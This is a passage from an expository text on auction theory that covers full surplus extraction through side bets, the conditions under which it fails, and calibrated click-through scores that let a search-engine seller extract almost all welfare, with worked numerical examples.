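Near independence, the result requires that bidders can pay any amount and care only about their average gain. According to Amarante, Jacques Robert showed in 1991 that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk. In the example with p = 0.51, if no bidder can lose more than 2, the largest bet that a bidder with value 1 will accept collects 0.08 of the 0.49 rent of a bidder with value 2. Without that limit, full extraction exposes a bidder with value 1 to a nearly even gamble between winning 12 and losing 12.5. The average gain is zero, so a risk-averse bidder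 would want to be paid to accept it.

If bidders must never lose money, side bets in this example collect nothing even with p = 3/4. A bidder with value 1 makes no profit in the auction against a rival of either value, so her schedule cannot charge her anything, and a bidder with value 2 can choose that schedule and avoid charges too. Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg (2011), in *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy*, doubt that people would join an auction that commonly charges them far more than their value. They look instead for the best auction that never charges a bidder more than she bid, and show that linear programming can find it efficiently, given a list of the possible value combinations and their probabilities.

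Large bets cannot fully explain why sellers avoid the scheme, since the fee is only 3/8 when p = 3/4. Crémer himself, in a remark that Amarante quotes, said he would not sell a good this way and added, "The puzzle is to understand why." He noted that values are often highly correlated in practice, yet sellers still use ordinary auctions. Amarante argues that this is because ordinary auctions base payments on bids alone. Two bidders with the same value but different beliefs make the same bid, so the bids do not contain all the information required for the side bets. He proves that under this restriction full extraction fails for a substantial set of environments.

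The seller must also know the bidders' beliefs precisely. Suppose the seller sets the bet for p = 0.51, but the true figure is 0.52. The bet then costs a bidder with value 2 an average of 0.735, more than her rent of 0.48, so she stays away. A bidder with value 1 gains 0.245 on average from the bet, so she takes part. In *Uncertainty and robustness of surplus extraction*, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2022) study a seller who knows only that each bidder's beliefs lie in some set. They find a version of the Crémer and McLean condition for sets of beliefs. Under this condition, full extraction is neither typical nor exceptional.

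### Bidders who investigate or collude

In a plain second-price auction, a bidder gains nothing by learning her rival's value, but a side bet makes that information valuable. With p = 3/4, a bidder who secretly learns her rival's value can take part only when that value is 1 and earn 3/16 on average instead of zero. With p = 0.51, the same strategy earns her about 6.2 on average, several times the value of the item.

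Sushil Bikhchandani showed in 2010 that this incentive destroys full extraction. Yamashita (2018) studies what a seller should do about it in *Revenue guarantees in auctions with a (correlated) common prior and additional information*, assuming that bidders may have any extra information about each other and that the seller judges an auction by its worst-case revenue. The second-price auction is then the best among auctions that always allocate efficiently. Under some regularity conditions, its revenue falls short of the expected highest value by an amount of order 1/N for N bidders, and no other auction can guarantee a shortfall that shrinks faster.

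In Yamashita's analysis, the seller does worst when bidders have learned enough that their values are independent given what they know, but have not learned all the values. Side bets then fail because one bidder's remaining private information does not help predict another's. If all the bidders knew all the values, the seller could extract the full surplus again.

Some side bets can still work when bidders can investigate further. Bikhchandani and Obara (2011), in *Mechanism Design with Information Acquisition*, consider bidders who can secretly pay for more information about an unknown state of the world that affects the item's value. They define a robust lottery as a menu of bets where further research would not change a bidder's choice and her average payoff from the bet is zero whatever she learns. If such a menu exists, the seller can extract the full surplus. This requirement is demanding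 because if research can reveal the rival's report itself, as in the two-value example, no side bet remains fair.

Bidders can exploit the bets more easily by colluding than by doing research. With p = 3/4, two bidders who agree always to report 1 bring the price down to 1 and collect 1/8 each on their bets, so the seller ends up with 3/4 instead of 13/8. With p = 0.51, the seller would have to pay them about 12 each. A colluder whose value is 2 has a reason to break the agreement, because bidding honestly would win her the item for certain instead of by a coin toss, a gain of 1/2. But with p = 0.51 this would cost her partner 24.5, so the partner has a strong reason to enforce the agreement. In 2000 Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort worked out the best mechanism for a seller who faces collusion, though Yamashita notes that they treat only the case of two agents with two types each.

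### Bidders with different values and the same beliefs

A side bet separates bidders by their beliefs about others. In 2004 Zvika Neeman objected that beliefs need not reveal values. Suppose that in the example with p = 3/4, a few bidders with value 2 believe, like those with value 1, that the rival has value 1 with probability 3/4. They expect a profit of 3/4 from the auction. Any schedule has the same expected cost for them as for bidders with value 1, who make no profit and would refuse a schedule with a positive expected cost, so the bidders with value 2 keep the whole 3/4.

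How common such cases are depends on whether the number of types is fixed, where a type is a bidder's value together with her beliefs. Crémer and McLean fix it, and almost every set of beliefs then passes their test, as every p except 1/2 does in the example. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that this result depends on fixing the number. If the analyst also allows mixtures of possible environments, each mixture contains the types from both environments it combines. If even one environment has two types with the same beliefs but different values, full extraction fails in every mixture that includes it and is therefore generically impossible.

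*Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction* (Chen and Xiong, 2013) also drops the fixed number of types but reaches the opposite conclusion. It uses a topological notion of "generic": roughly, a property is typical if a small change to any environment can produce it. *Beliefs, payoffs, information* likewise finds that beliefs revealing values is topologically typical when bidders form beliefs about a rich enough set of things. Both conclusions can be right because a set can be topologically large but negligible in measure or geometric terms. For example, one can put a tiny interval around every fraction on the number line. The intervals come arbitrarily close to every point, but their total length can be as small as one likes.

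The topological result is of limited use to a seller. If the belief of the awkward bidders with value 2 moves from 0.75 to 0.74, the seller can distinguish them from the bidders with value 1. Their rent is now 0.74. To collect it, the seller needs a bet whose two outcomes differ by at least 74, because a difference of 0.01 in probability has to produce a difference of 0.74 in average cost. According to Amarante, McAfee and Reny wrote that the theory's success "casts doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm".

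### Creating correlation by secret randomisation

Most of these difficulties arise because the side bets depend on the rival's value, which the seller does not control. A seller who controls what bidders learn can base the bets on something else. In *Information disclosure and full surplus extraction in mechanism design*, Krähmer (2020) has the seller secretly randomise the information structure. The bidder sees the message but not which structure produced it, and the seller knows the structure but not the message. If the message contains a clue about the structure, the two are correlated even when the bidders' values are independent.

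Here is a simple case. Two bidders have independent values of 1 or 2, equally likely, and at first know nothing about them. The seller can let each bidder inspect the item but cannot see what she finds. For each bidder the seller secretly draws a number from 1 to 4 and sets up the inspection so that the result comes in code:

- If her value is 2, the bidder learns whether the number is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}.
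- If her value is 1, she learns whether it is in {1, 4} or in {2, 3}.

Either way, she learns her value from the message. The number alone gives no information about her value, because the seller drew the number independently of that value. But each of the four possible messages leads her to a different belief about the number, and none of these beliefs is a weighted average of the others, so the 1988 condition holds.

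The seller then runs a second-price auction and asks each bidder which pair she was shown. A bidder pays 1/2 for naming {1, 2} or {3, 4} and nothing for naming {1, 4} or {2, 3}. She also pays a penalty of 1 if the pair she names does not contain the secret number. A bidder with value 2 expects a rent of 1/2 from the auction, because half the time her rival has value 1. If she is honest, the charge takes all of it. If she pretends to have value 1, she has to guess a pair and is wrong half the time, so her expected penalty is also 1/2. A slightly higher penalty makes honesty strictly better for her. The seller expects 5/4 from the auction and 1/2 from the charges, for a total of 7/4, which is the expected highest value.

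Honest bidders never pay the penalty here, and the seller chooses how strong the correlation is, so the enormous bets of the 0.51 case do not arise. Bidders also gain nothing by researching their rival. But a bidder with value 2 still loses 1/2 whenever the rival also has value 2.

The scheme relies on the seller's honesty, because nobody else knows the secret number and the seller could announce a false one to collect the penalty. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (2025) raises this problem for a seller who holds a private prediction of the buyer's value. The seller can extract the full surplus if the mechanism keeps the prediction hidden, but the paper regards such mechanisms as non-credible and focuses on mechanisms that reveal the prediction. In the coded inspection, the seller could deposit the number with a third party in advance, much as Vickrey proposed for sealed bids.

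A signal hidden from the buyer can help the seller even when the seller does not know whether it is accurate. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (Tang, Tao and Wang, 2026) studies a seller whose signal is either the buyer's exact value or a random draw from the same distribution, where only the buyer knows which. The seller sets a default price based on the signal and offers a discount if the buyer can guess the signal. A suitable version of this mechanism earns the buyer's full value when the signal is accurate and at least half of the best ordinary revenue when it is not. Posting the signal as the price would also earn the full value when the signal is accurate, but would guarantee nothing otherwise. A more elaborate mechanism earns about 82 percent of the full value when the signal is accurate and about 82 percent of the best ordinary revenue when it is not.

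### Charging for access to information

The coded inspection works by correlating bidders' information with something the seller knows. Eső and Szentes (2007), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Auctions and the Handicap Auction*, rule that out. Their bidders start with private estimates of their values, and information is independent across bidders. The seller can let each bidder learn more, but she doesn't see what they learn. Her remaining advantage is that she can charge for the information before releasing it.

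They divide what a bidder eventually knows into two parts, her original estimate and a shock. The shock is the rank of her true value among all the values that were possible given her estimate, so it is independent of the estimate and contains only what is new to her. Under their assumptions, the seller does best by releasing all the information, and she earns as much as if she could observe the shocks, so bidders profit only from what they knew at the start.

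In two of their applications, the seller can achieve this with a handicap auction. Each bidder first buys a price premium from a menu, where smaller premiums cost more. The seller then releases the information and runs a second-price auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid plus her premium. With one bidder, this amounts to a menu of call options, each a right to buy later at a fixed price.

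Suppose a single buyer's estimate v is uniform on [0, 1] and her true value is v plus independent noise. Her option lets her buy at 1 − v. A buyer with an estimate of 0.8 pays more for the option and can later buy at 0.2, while one with an estimate of 0.5 can buy at 0.5. If the second buyer's true value is 0.4, she does not buy, although the item is worth nothing to the seller. The seller accepts this loss of welfare because cheaper terms for buyers with low estimates would also attract buyers with high ones. Full extraction therefore fails whenever bidders start with private information of this kind. If they start with none, the scheme reduces to the entry fee.

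*Selling supplemental information* (2025) studies a data broker selling to a customer who already has some private information. If the customer is choosing between two actions, the broker can collect the entire gain from full information. The broker generally can't do this when there are more actions and states.

A seller with several products and one buyer may need neither side bets nor access fees. *Multi-Dimensional Screening with Endogenous Information Disclosure* (2025) proves that if the seller tells the buyer only which product suits her best, posted prices earn the full expected welfare whenever swapping the products' labels would leave the joint distribution of values unchanged. For example, if two products have independent values uniform on [0, 1], the better product is worth 2/3 on average and the other 1/3. The seller posts a price of 2/3 for each, the buyer takes the better one,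 and revenue equals the expected highest value.

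## How nearly equal scores extract the surplus in click-through auctions

Crémer and McLean take the bidders' information as given and design payments to fit it. Bergemann, Duetting and colleagues instead keep the payment rule of an existing auction, the one search engines use to sell advertising space, and design only the information. Advertisers pay when somebody clicks, and the seller's estimates of each ad's chance of a click help decide who wins and at what price. If the advertisers are alike before the estimates are made, the seller can choose estimates that are correct on average and still earn almost the full expected welfare.

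### Ranking and pricing by expected clicks

Suppose a page has room for one ad. Advertiser i gains vᵢ from each click, and her click-through rate rᵢ is the probability that this visitor clicks on her ad if the page shows it. Showing the ad is worth vᵢrᵢ to her on average. The rate varies by visitor. The seller observes it, while the advertisers know only the distribution of the rates. If the seller can only estimate the rate, rᵢ can stand for the seller's best estimate. The values per click are fixed, and the seller and all the advertisers know them. This is a strong assumption, and Bergemann and colleagues expect that the seller could extract only part of the surplus without it.

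The seller assigns each advertiser a score sᵢ, a calibrated estimate of her rate. The auction then works as follows:

- Each advertiser bids an amount per click.
- The advertiser with the highest product of bid and score wins the space.
- The winner pays only if the visitor clicks. Her price per click is the runner-up's product divided by her own score, which is the lowest bid that would still have won.

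For example, if A bids 2 with a score of 0.10 and B bids 3 with a score of 0.05, their products of bid and score are 0.20 and 0.15. A wins despite her lower bid, and she pays 0.15/0.10 = 1.50 if the visitor clicks.

These are the rules of the generalized second-price auction, applied to a single space. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz's *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* shows that truthful bidding is generally not an equilibrium when there are several spaces. With one space, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy by Vickrey's argument, applied to the price and value of a click. An advertiser's true click-through rate determines how many clicks she gets, so it changes the size of her gain or loss from winning but not its sign.

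An advertiser therefore has no reason to look at her score. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Calibrated Click-Through Auctions*, point out that this makes the click-through auction unlike almost every other auction in the literature on information design. The seller's information affects who wins and what she pays, but it never changes a bid. The winner's curse that made an uninformed bidder bid cautiously in the earlier example cannot arise here. In practice, choosing an information structure for this auction means choosing a model that predicts clicks, and Bergemann and colleagues ask which calibrated model earns the seller the most.

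### What the seller needs from the scores

From here on, let every value per click be 1. This loses no generality, because multiplying each advertiser's rate and score by her value per click leaves the ranking and the expected payments unchanged. An advertiser's rate is then also the value of the space to her, and the ceiling on revenue is the expected highest rate. In any one auction, the seller's expected revenue is

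(winner's true rate) · (runner-up's score) / (winner's score).

The fraction is the price per click. It never exceeds 1, so the winner never pays more for a click than it is worth to her, and losers pay nothing. No bidder can lose money, whatever the outcome. By contrast, the side bets in the earlier example with weak correlation could cost a bidder about six times the highest possible value.

Revenue is close to the full expected welfare if the advertiser with the highest click-through rate nearly always wins and the runner-up's score is nearly as high as the winner's. If scores did not have to be calibrated, the seller would give the best advertiser 1 and the next best 0.99, but a calibrated score of 1 requires that a click be certain.

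The goal is still possible with calibrated scores. If each score remains the best estimate of its owner's rate even when the other scores are known, the winner's expected rate equals her score. The two cancel in the formula, and the seller earns the runner-up's score. With two bidders, this averages no more than the revenue from disclosing nothing, as shown earlier. To earn more, the seller needs winners whose ads attract more clicks than their scores predict.

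A calibrated score allows this because it only has to match an advertiser's true click rate on average across all the auctions where she receives that score, including those she loses. An advertiser with a score of 0.75 might win when her rate is 1 and lose when it is 1/2. Winning then implies that her rate is higher than her score, the opposite of the winner's curse. The seller benefits because the price per click depends on the scores, but the number of clicks she pays for depends on her true rate.

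### Two bidders with independent rates

Bergemann and colleagues' first example has two bidders. Each bidder's click-through rate is 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other's. At least one bidder has rate 1 in three of the four equally likely cases, so the ceiling on the seller's expected revenue is 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 1/2 = 7/8.

If the seller discloses nothing, both scores are 3/4 and the price per click is 1. A coin toss picks the winner, so revenue is 3/4. With full disclosure, revenue is only 5/8, because the price per click falls to 1/2 whenever the click-through rates differ.

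The seller can do better with just two scores on either side of the average, 3/4 − e and 3/4 + e, where e is a small positive number. Call them low and high. The table lists every combination of rates and scores that can occur:

| Bidder 1's rate | Bidder 2's rate | Scores | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | both low | e |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | both high | 1/4 − e |
| 1/2 | 1 | low for bidder 1, high for bidder 2 | 1/4 |
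| 1 | 1/2 | high for bidder 1, low for bidder 2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | both low | 1/4 − e |
| 1 | 1 | both high | e |

When the rates differ, the bidder with the higher rate gets the higher score. The rows with equal rates look backwards, because two bidders with rate 1 almost always get the low score, while two with rate 1/2 almost always get the high one.

The seller needs this reversal to bring the scores close together. If bidders with equal rates instead received the scores that matched those rates, everyone with a low score would have rate 1/2 and everyone with a high score would have rate 1. The calibrated scores would then be 1/2 and 1, which is full disclosure. To move the scores towards the middle, the seller must give some bidders with rate 1 the low score and some bidders with rate 1/2 the high one. Doing this when the rates differ would help the bidder with the lower rate win. When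 the rates are equal, it does no harm, because welfare is the same whoever wins and equal scores keep the price per click at 1.

To check calibration, take bidder 1 when her score is low. This happens with probability e + 1/4 + (1/4 − e) = 1/2. Her rate is 1/2 in the first two of these cases and 1 in the third, so her average rate is

[(1/4 + e) · 1/2 + (1/4 − e) · 1] / (1/2) = 3/4 − e,

as required. The same calculation for the high score gives 3/4 + e. The two rows with the small probability e create the gap between the scores. Without them, both scores would average exactly 3/4, and the seller could not rank the bidders.

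Revenue has two parts. Half the time the rates are equal, the price per click is 1, and the seller collects the common rate, which contributes 1/4 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1 = 3/8. The other half of the time, the bidder with rate 1 wins at a price per click of (3/4 − e)/(3/4 + e). Total revenue is

3/8 + ½ · (3 − 4e)/(3 + 4e).

Revenue is 0.862 with e = 0.01 and 0.874 with e = 0.001, compared with a ceiling of 7/8, or 0.875. The scheme earns more than revealing nothing whenever e is below 3/28, or about 0.107. At e = 1/4, the table amounts to full disclosure. The seller can get as close to 7/8 as she likes but cannot reach it, because at e = 0 the scores are equal, a coin toss picks the winner again, and revenue drops back to 3/4.

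Bidder 1's score alone carries almost no information about her rate, but the two scores together nearly determine both rates. If the scores differ, they identify both rates exactly. If both scores are low, both rates are 1 with probability 1 − 4e. The structure is therefore correlated in the sense defined earlier, although the rates are independent.

The example also shows that calibration only weakly constrains any single prediction. Bergemann and colleagues distinguish calibrated scores from unbiased ones, which would average 1/2 among bidders whose rate is 1/2. In the example, those bidders' scores average 3/4 − 4e², almost the same as for bidders whose rate is 1.

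### Two bidders whose rates always differ

The reversal works only if the bidders sometimes have equal rates. In the second example they never do, because one bidder has rate 1 and the other has rate 1/2, with each equally likely to have the higher rate. The ceiling on revenue is now 1. The seller still earns 3/4 by disclosing nothing and 1/2 by disclosing everything.

If the seller used two scores and always gave the higher one to the stronger bidder, calibration would again force them to be 1 and 1/2. Bergemann and colleagues use three scores instead, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9375, each 25 percent above the one before. Whichever bidder is stronger, the seller chooses the pair of scores with these probabilities:

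| Score of the bidder with rate 1/2 | Score of the bidder with rate 1 | Probability | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2/15 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 6/15 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.9375 | 6/15 | 0.8 |
| 0.9375 | 0.9375 | 1/15 | 1 |

One can check calibration by counting how often each score occurs in 15 typical auctions.

- A score of 0.6 goes to the weaker bidder 8 times and to the stronger one twice. The average rate is (8 · ½ + 2 · 1)/10 = 0.6.
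- A score of 0.75 goes to each of them 6 times. The average rate is 0.75.
- A score of 0.9375 goes to the weaker bidder once and to the stronger one 7 times. The average rate is (1 · ½ + 7 · 1)/8 = 0.9375.

The middle score matters most. A bidder who receives it loses to a rival with a score of 0.9375 when she is weak and beats a rival with a score of 0.6 when she is strong, so the better bidder always wins even though the middle score is right only on average.

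The scores differ with probability 4/5, and the seller then earns 0.8. They tie with probability 1/5, and the seller then charges 1 per click to a randomly chosen winner, whose click-through rate averages 3/4. Total revenue is 4/5 · 0.8 + 1/5 · 0.75 = 0.79. A fair coin picks the wrong bidder in half of the ties, so the allocation is inefficient with probability 1/10. Bergemann and colleagues give this probability as 1/5, which is the probability of a tie.

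Splitting the shortfall from the ceiling as before shows what the seller has gained and given up:

| Policy | Revenue | Lost welfare | Bidder surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose everything | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Disclose nothing | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Three scores | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Charging per click is essential to this gain. *Optimal Calibrated Signaling in Digital Auctions* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies auctions in which the winner pays for the ad view whether or not anyone clicks, and bidders bid their scores. Under those rules, the seller using the three scores here would earn the average of the lower score, about 0.68, which is less than she earns by revealing nothing. With payment per click, she earns 0.79 from the same scores because the winner's ad attracts more clicks than its score predicts.

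### More scores, closer together

The three-score scheme leaves bidders a surplus because neighbouring scores are 25 percent apart. The general construction adds more scores and moves them closer together. Let one bidder have the higher rate h and the other the lower rate l, either way round with equal probability. The scores form a geometric sequence around the average rate,

s₀ = (l + h)/2 and sₖ = s₀ · (1 + d)ᵏ for k from −K to K,

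with K small enough that all of them lie between l and h. The steps are geometric because the price per click depends on the ratio of the two scores. If the bidders are always one step apart, that price is always 1/(1 + d).

The seller therefore puts the stronger bidder one step above the weaker one whenever possible. Let xₖ be the probability that the weaker bidder gets sₖ and the stronger one gets sₖ₊₁. A bidder can then receive a score sₖ from the interior of the sequence in two ways. Either she has rate l and her rival is one step above her, or she has rate h and her rival is one step below. The probabilities of these two cases are in the ratio xₖ to xₖ₋₁, so the score is calibrated if

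xₖ · (sₖ − l) = xₖ₋₁ · (h − sₖ).

On the left is the amount by which the score overstates the low rate, weighted by how often this happens. On the right is the weighted amount by which it understates the high rate. Rearranging gives each probability in terms of the one before:

xₖ = xₖ₋₁ · (h − sₖ)/(sₖ − l).

At s₀ the factor is 1, so the two middle pairs are equally likely. Above s₀ the factor is less than 1, and below s₀ it is more than 1, so the probabilities shrink towards both ends of the sequence.

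The lowest and highest scores need separate treatment. No step lies below s₋ₖ (with k = K), so if the bidders were always one step apart, only weaker bidders would receive the lowest score and their average rate would be l, which is too low. The seller corrects this by sometimes giving both bidders the lowest score. In such a tie one bidder has rate l and the other has rate h, so the average is (l + h)/2, and a suitable number of ties raises the overall average to the score. At the top, the seller uses ties in the same way to bring the average down. Writing a for the lowest score, b for the highest, and x(a) and x(b) for the probabilities of the neighbouring pairs that contain them, the ties need probabilities

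y = x(a) · (a − l)/(l + h − 2a) at the bottom and
z = x(b) · (h − b)/(2b − l − h) at the top.

Finally, the seller scales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With l = 1/2, h = 1, d = 1/4 and K = 1, these formulas reproduce the three-score example.

Revenue is h/(1 + d) when the bidders are one step apart and (l + h)/2 when they tie, so

R = (1 − y − z) · h/(1 + d) + (y + z) · (l + h)/2.

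As d shrinks, h/(1 + d) approaches h. We still need to show that ties become rare. The highest score also approaches h, so it needs hardly any correction. The lowest score becomes very rare, although it does not approach l. Its pair is the least likely in the lower half of the sequence, and the number of pairs in that half grows roughly in proportion to 1/d. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so the smallest must go to zero. The probability of a tie at the bottom is at most a fixed multiple of that smallest probability.

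When the rates are 1/2 and 1, and the seller fits in as many steps as possible, the construction gives these results:

| Gap between neighbouring scores | Number of scores | Probability of a tie | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 3 | 0.200 | 0.790 |
| 10 percent | 7 | 0.009 | 0.908 |
| 5 percent | 11 | 0.004 | 0.952 |
| 1 percent | 57 | below 0.001 | 0.990 |

With seven or more scores, there are almost no ties, and nearly all of the shortfall is the small discount 1 − 1/(1 + d) that the winner gets on each click.

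If the lower rate is above zero, the seller can avoid all ties by starting the sequence of scores at l and ending it at h. Only weaker bidders receive the score l, and only stronger bidders receive the score h, so both scores are calibrated without correction. With rates of 1/2 and 1, the five scores 0.5, 0.595, 0.707, 0.841 and 1 always rank the bidders correctly, and the seller earns 0.841. Chen and colleagues use the same geometric sequence for bidders with private values per click. They set the highest score equal to the higher rate and note that no ties remain if the lowest score equals the lower rate.

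### From one pair of bidders to any number

The construction for two rates is the main step in proving a more general theorem. An environment is symmetric if exchanging the bidders' names leaves the joint distribution of the products vᵢrᵢ unchanged. Bergemann and colleagues prove that in every symmetric environment, with any number of bidders, some calibrated and correlated information structure brings revenue arbitrarily close to the maximum expected welfare. This holds whether the rates are independent or correlated.

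The proof of the general case pairs each list of rates with the list that swaps its two highest rates. By symmetry, the two lists are equally likely. For example, (0.9, 0.6, 0.2) is paired with (0.6, 0.9, 0.2). Within this pair, bidders 1 and 2 face the two-bidder problem with l = 0.6 and h = 0.9, so the seller gives them scores from a sequence between 0.6 and 0.9. Bidder 3's score is her true rate, 0.2. This is lower than both other scores, so she neither wins nor affects the price, and revenue from the two lists is close to 0.9.

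The seller pairs up all the lists in this way, choosing at random among bidders who tie for second place. If two bidders tie for first place, the seller only needs to give everyone a true score, and competition between the two leaders drives the price per click up to 1.

The last step is to combine the separate schemes into one. A bidder who receives a score of 0.75 doesn't know which pair of lists it came from. But her average rate given that score is 0.75 in every scheme that uses it, so it is also 0.75 across the schemes, and the combined structure is calibrated. No bidder changes her bid when the seller mixes the schemes, so the combined revenue is the average of the separate revenues. Each scheme's revenue can be made arbitrarily close to the highest rate in its lists, so the combined revenue can be made arbitrarily close to the expected highest rate.

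In the click-through version of the standard example with two uniform bidders, each bidder's value per click is 1, and the two click-through rates are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The seller can earn at most 2/3 in expectation, and earns 1/2 by revealing nothing. For each pair of rates, the seller can use a sequence from the lower rate to the higher one in steps of at most 1 percent. The bidder with the higher rate then always wins, and the seller collects at least 1/1.01 of that rate, so expected revenue is at least 0.660.

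The improvement is larger in the earlier example with three bidders and rates of 0 or 1. The seller earned at most 3/8 there using only information about each bidder's own rate, while correlated scores bring revenue arbitrarily close to the ceiling of 19/27, or about 0.704.

Bergemann and colleagues conclude that better click predictions do not necessarily improve auction results. The seller still benefits from knowing the click-through rates accurately, because otherwise the wrong advertiser may win. But in the two-bidder examples here, scores that fully reflected those accurate rates would reduce revenue, because they would be further apart and lower the price of clicks.

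### Bidders with different rates but the same average

The theorem assumes symmetry, but in some cases it is enough for the bidders to have equal average rates. Calibration requires each bidder's average score to equal her average rate, so if the average rates differ, the scores cannot always be close together, and in general the seller can extract only part of the surplus. For two bidders with two possible combinations of rates, Bergemann and colleagues prove that equal averages let the seller earn revenue arbitrarily close to the ceiling.

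Suppose the two bidders' click-through rates are (0.2, 0.4) or (0.8, 0.6) with equal probability. The rates rise and fall together, and both average 0.5, but bidder 1's rate varies much more. The seller can earn at most (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6. It earns 0.5 if it discloses nothing and 0.4 if it discloses everything.

The seller again uses a geometric sequence of scores, now around 0.5, and reserves the even-numbered steps for bidder 1 and the odd-numbered ones for bidder 2. Bidder 2 gets the step just above bidder 1's when the rates are (0.2, 0.4) and the step just below when they are (0.8, 0.6). The bidder with the higher rate therefore wins at a price per click close to 1.

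Calibration links the probabilities of neighbouring steps as before, but the two bidders now have different equations. At each of bidder 1's scores s, the two combinations of rates must occur in proportions that make her average rate equal to s:

(probability with rate 0.8) · (0.8 − s) = (probability with rate 0.2) · (s − 0.2).

The equation for bidder 2 has the same form, with 0.6 and 0.4 in place of 0.8 and 0.2. When s is close to 0.5, both equations require the two combinations to be about equally likely, and they are. The seller can therefore spread the probability almost evenly over many steps close to 0.5. This works except at the two ends of the sequence, whose share of the probability shrinks as the number of steps grows. The seller adjusts the centre of the sequence slightly so that the total probabilities of the two combinations are exactly right.

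This version converges more slowly than the symmetric one. In the proof, if neighbouring scores differ by a fraction d, the share of welfare lost is of order √d, because the range of scores must narrow while the number of steps increases.

### Why naming the winner earns less

In both two-bidder examples, the seller could also announce publicly which bidder has the higher rate, breaking ties at random. The right bidder would then always win, as she almost always does with a long sequence of private scores. But the seller would earn much less:

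| Example | Disclose nothing | Name the winner | Private scores | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rates of 1/2 or 1 | 3/4 | 5/8 | close to 7/8 | 7/8 |
| One rate of 1/2 and one of 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | close to 1 | 1 |

In the first example, the click-through rate of the bidder the seller names averages 7/8, and the other bidder's averages 5/8. These are the calibrated scores after the announcement, so the price per click is 5/7 and revenue is 7/8 · 5/7 = 5/8. In the second example, the announcement reveals both rates, so revenue is the same as under full disclosure. The earlier bound for two bidders covers every public announcement, because a bidder who has heard everything her rival has heard learns nothing from the rival's score.

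Keeping the scores private matters because the seller's gain depends on each score being correct on its own but not in combination with the other. A bidder who saw both scores would still bid her value per click. But if her score were 0.75 and her rival's 0.6, she could work out that her true click-through rate was 1, so 0.75 would no longer be the best estimate given both scores.

The low revenue from naming the winner appears to contradict the revelation principle, a standard result that lets a designer do without elaborate messages. Bergemann and Morris (2019) explain the argument in *Information Design*. Every message leads its recipient to take some action, so the designer can label each message with that action and merge messages that share a label without changing what anybody does. A two-bidder auction for one space has only two possible outcomes, which suggests that two public messages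 should be enough.

Merging messages is harmless if a message matters only through the action it leads to. In the click-through auction, the bidders' actions don't depend on the messages, but the scores directly affect the price. In the second example, merging all the cases where bidder 1 wins replaces many pairs of nearly equal scores with the single pair (1, 1/2). Bidder 1 still wins, but her price per click falls from almost 1 to 1/2.

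Bergemann and colleagues attribute the failure to their decision to keep the auction's rules fixed, which limits the messages bidders can send to the seller. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, had already shown which restrictions on messages preserve the revelation principle.

A seller who knew every value per click and could rewrite the auction rules would not need the scores, because she could show the ad with the highest product vᵢrᵢ and charge that advertiser vᵢ for each click. According to Chen and colleagues, Daskalakis and colleagues found something similar in a more general setting, where a seller who designs the auction and the information together does best by telling bidders nothing and using what she knows to set the allocation and payments. With near-equal scores, a seller who must keep the existing auction can earn almost as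 much as one who can replace it.

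## Private signals when the winner pays for the item itself

An advertiser in a click-through auction can ignore her score because she pays only for clicks, and she knows what a click is worth to her. In most auctions the winner pays for the item itself, whatever it proves to be worth. A bidder therefore has to estimate its value before she bids, and if she wins after overestimating it badly, she loses money. In these auctions, the seller's signals affect the price only by changing what people bid.

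Nearly equal scores stop working under these rules. In an example from Bergemann, Duetting and colleagues, two rates are independently 1/2 or 1, and the scores lie just below or just above 3/4. We can treat the rates as values and the scores as private signals, and assume for now that both bidders bid their signals.

- When both signals are low, both bidders almost always value the item at 1. A bidder with a low signal should therefore bid slightly more, so that she wins these ties outright and pays about 3/4 for an item worth about 1.
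- When both signals are high, both bidders almost always value the item at 1/2. A bidder with a high signal should bid slightly less, so that she loses these ties.

Bidding the signals is therefore not an equilibrium. Even if bidders did so, the price would never be much above 3/4, so the seller would fall short of the 7/8 ceiling. In the click-through auction, a winner whose rate exceeded her score paid for the extra clicks, but here she keeps the extra value.

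With two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], the price must average nearly 2/3 for the seller to earn almost the full expected welfare. The price is the loser's bid, but the loser values the item at only 1/3 on average. The seller must therefore give her a good reason to bid about twice her value on average.

### Winning is news

A bid in a second-price auction amounts to a promise to buy at any price below it, where the price is the best rival bid. If the rivals know something the bidder doesn't, their bids contain information about the item, so she should judge each price separately. Let w(p) be the average value of the item to her, given her own signal, on the occasions when the best rival bid is p. Her expected profit from bidding b is

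Σ Pr(p) · (w(p) − p), summed over all prices p below b.

If the rivals know nothing relevant, w(p) is the same at every price and equals her posterior average. She should bid that average, because prices below it add to the sum and prices above it subtract. When w(p) varies, the average is a poor guide because it includes cases where she will not win.

This variation causes the winner's curse in the two-profile example of Badanidiyuru and colleagues, where the values are (1, 2) or (7, 7) with equal probability and only bidder 2 knows which. Bidder 1 would lose 1 if she won at a price of 2 and would only break even if she won at a price of 7, so she bids below 2.

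Now suppose that the seller instead informs only bidder 1. Bidder 2's average value is 4.5, and the best rival bid is 1 or 7. A price of 1 still means that the item is worth only 2 to her, but she gains 1 by winning. At a price of 7 she breaks even. Every bid above 1 is therefore equally good for her.

The winner's curse therefore depends on which bidder the seller keeps uninformed. Bidder 1 never values the item more than bidder 2 does, and she bids very low when she is uninformed. Bidder 2 has a reason to compete, but she only needs to beat a bid of 1, and nothing forces her to bid much higher. The seller earns about 1 on average if she bids just above 1, and 4, the same as under full disclosure, if she bids 7 or more. To force a high bid, the seller needs cases where the uninformed bidder would profit from winning at a high price.

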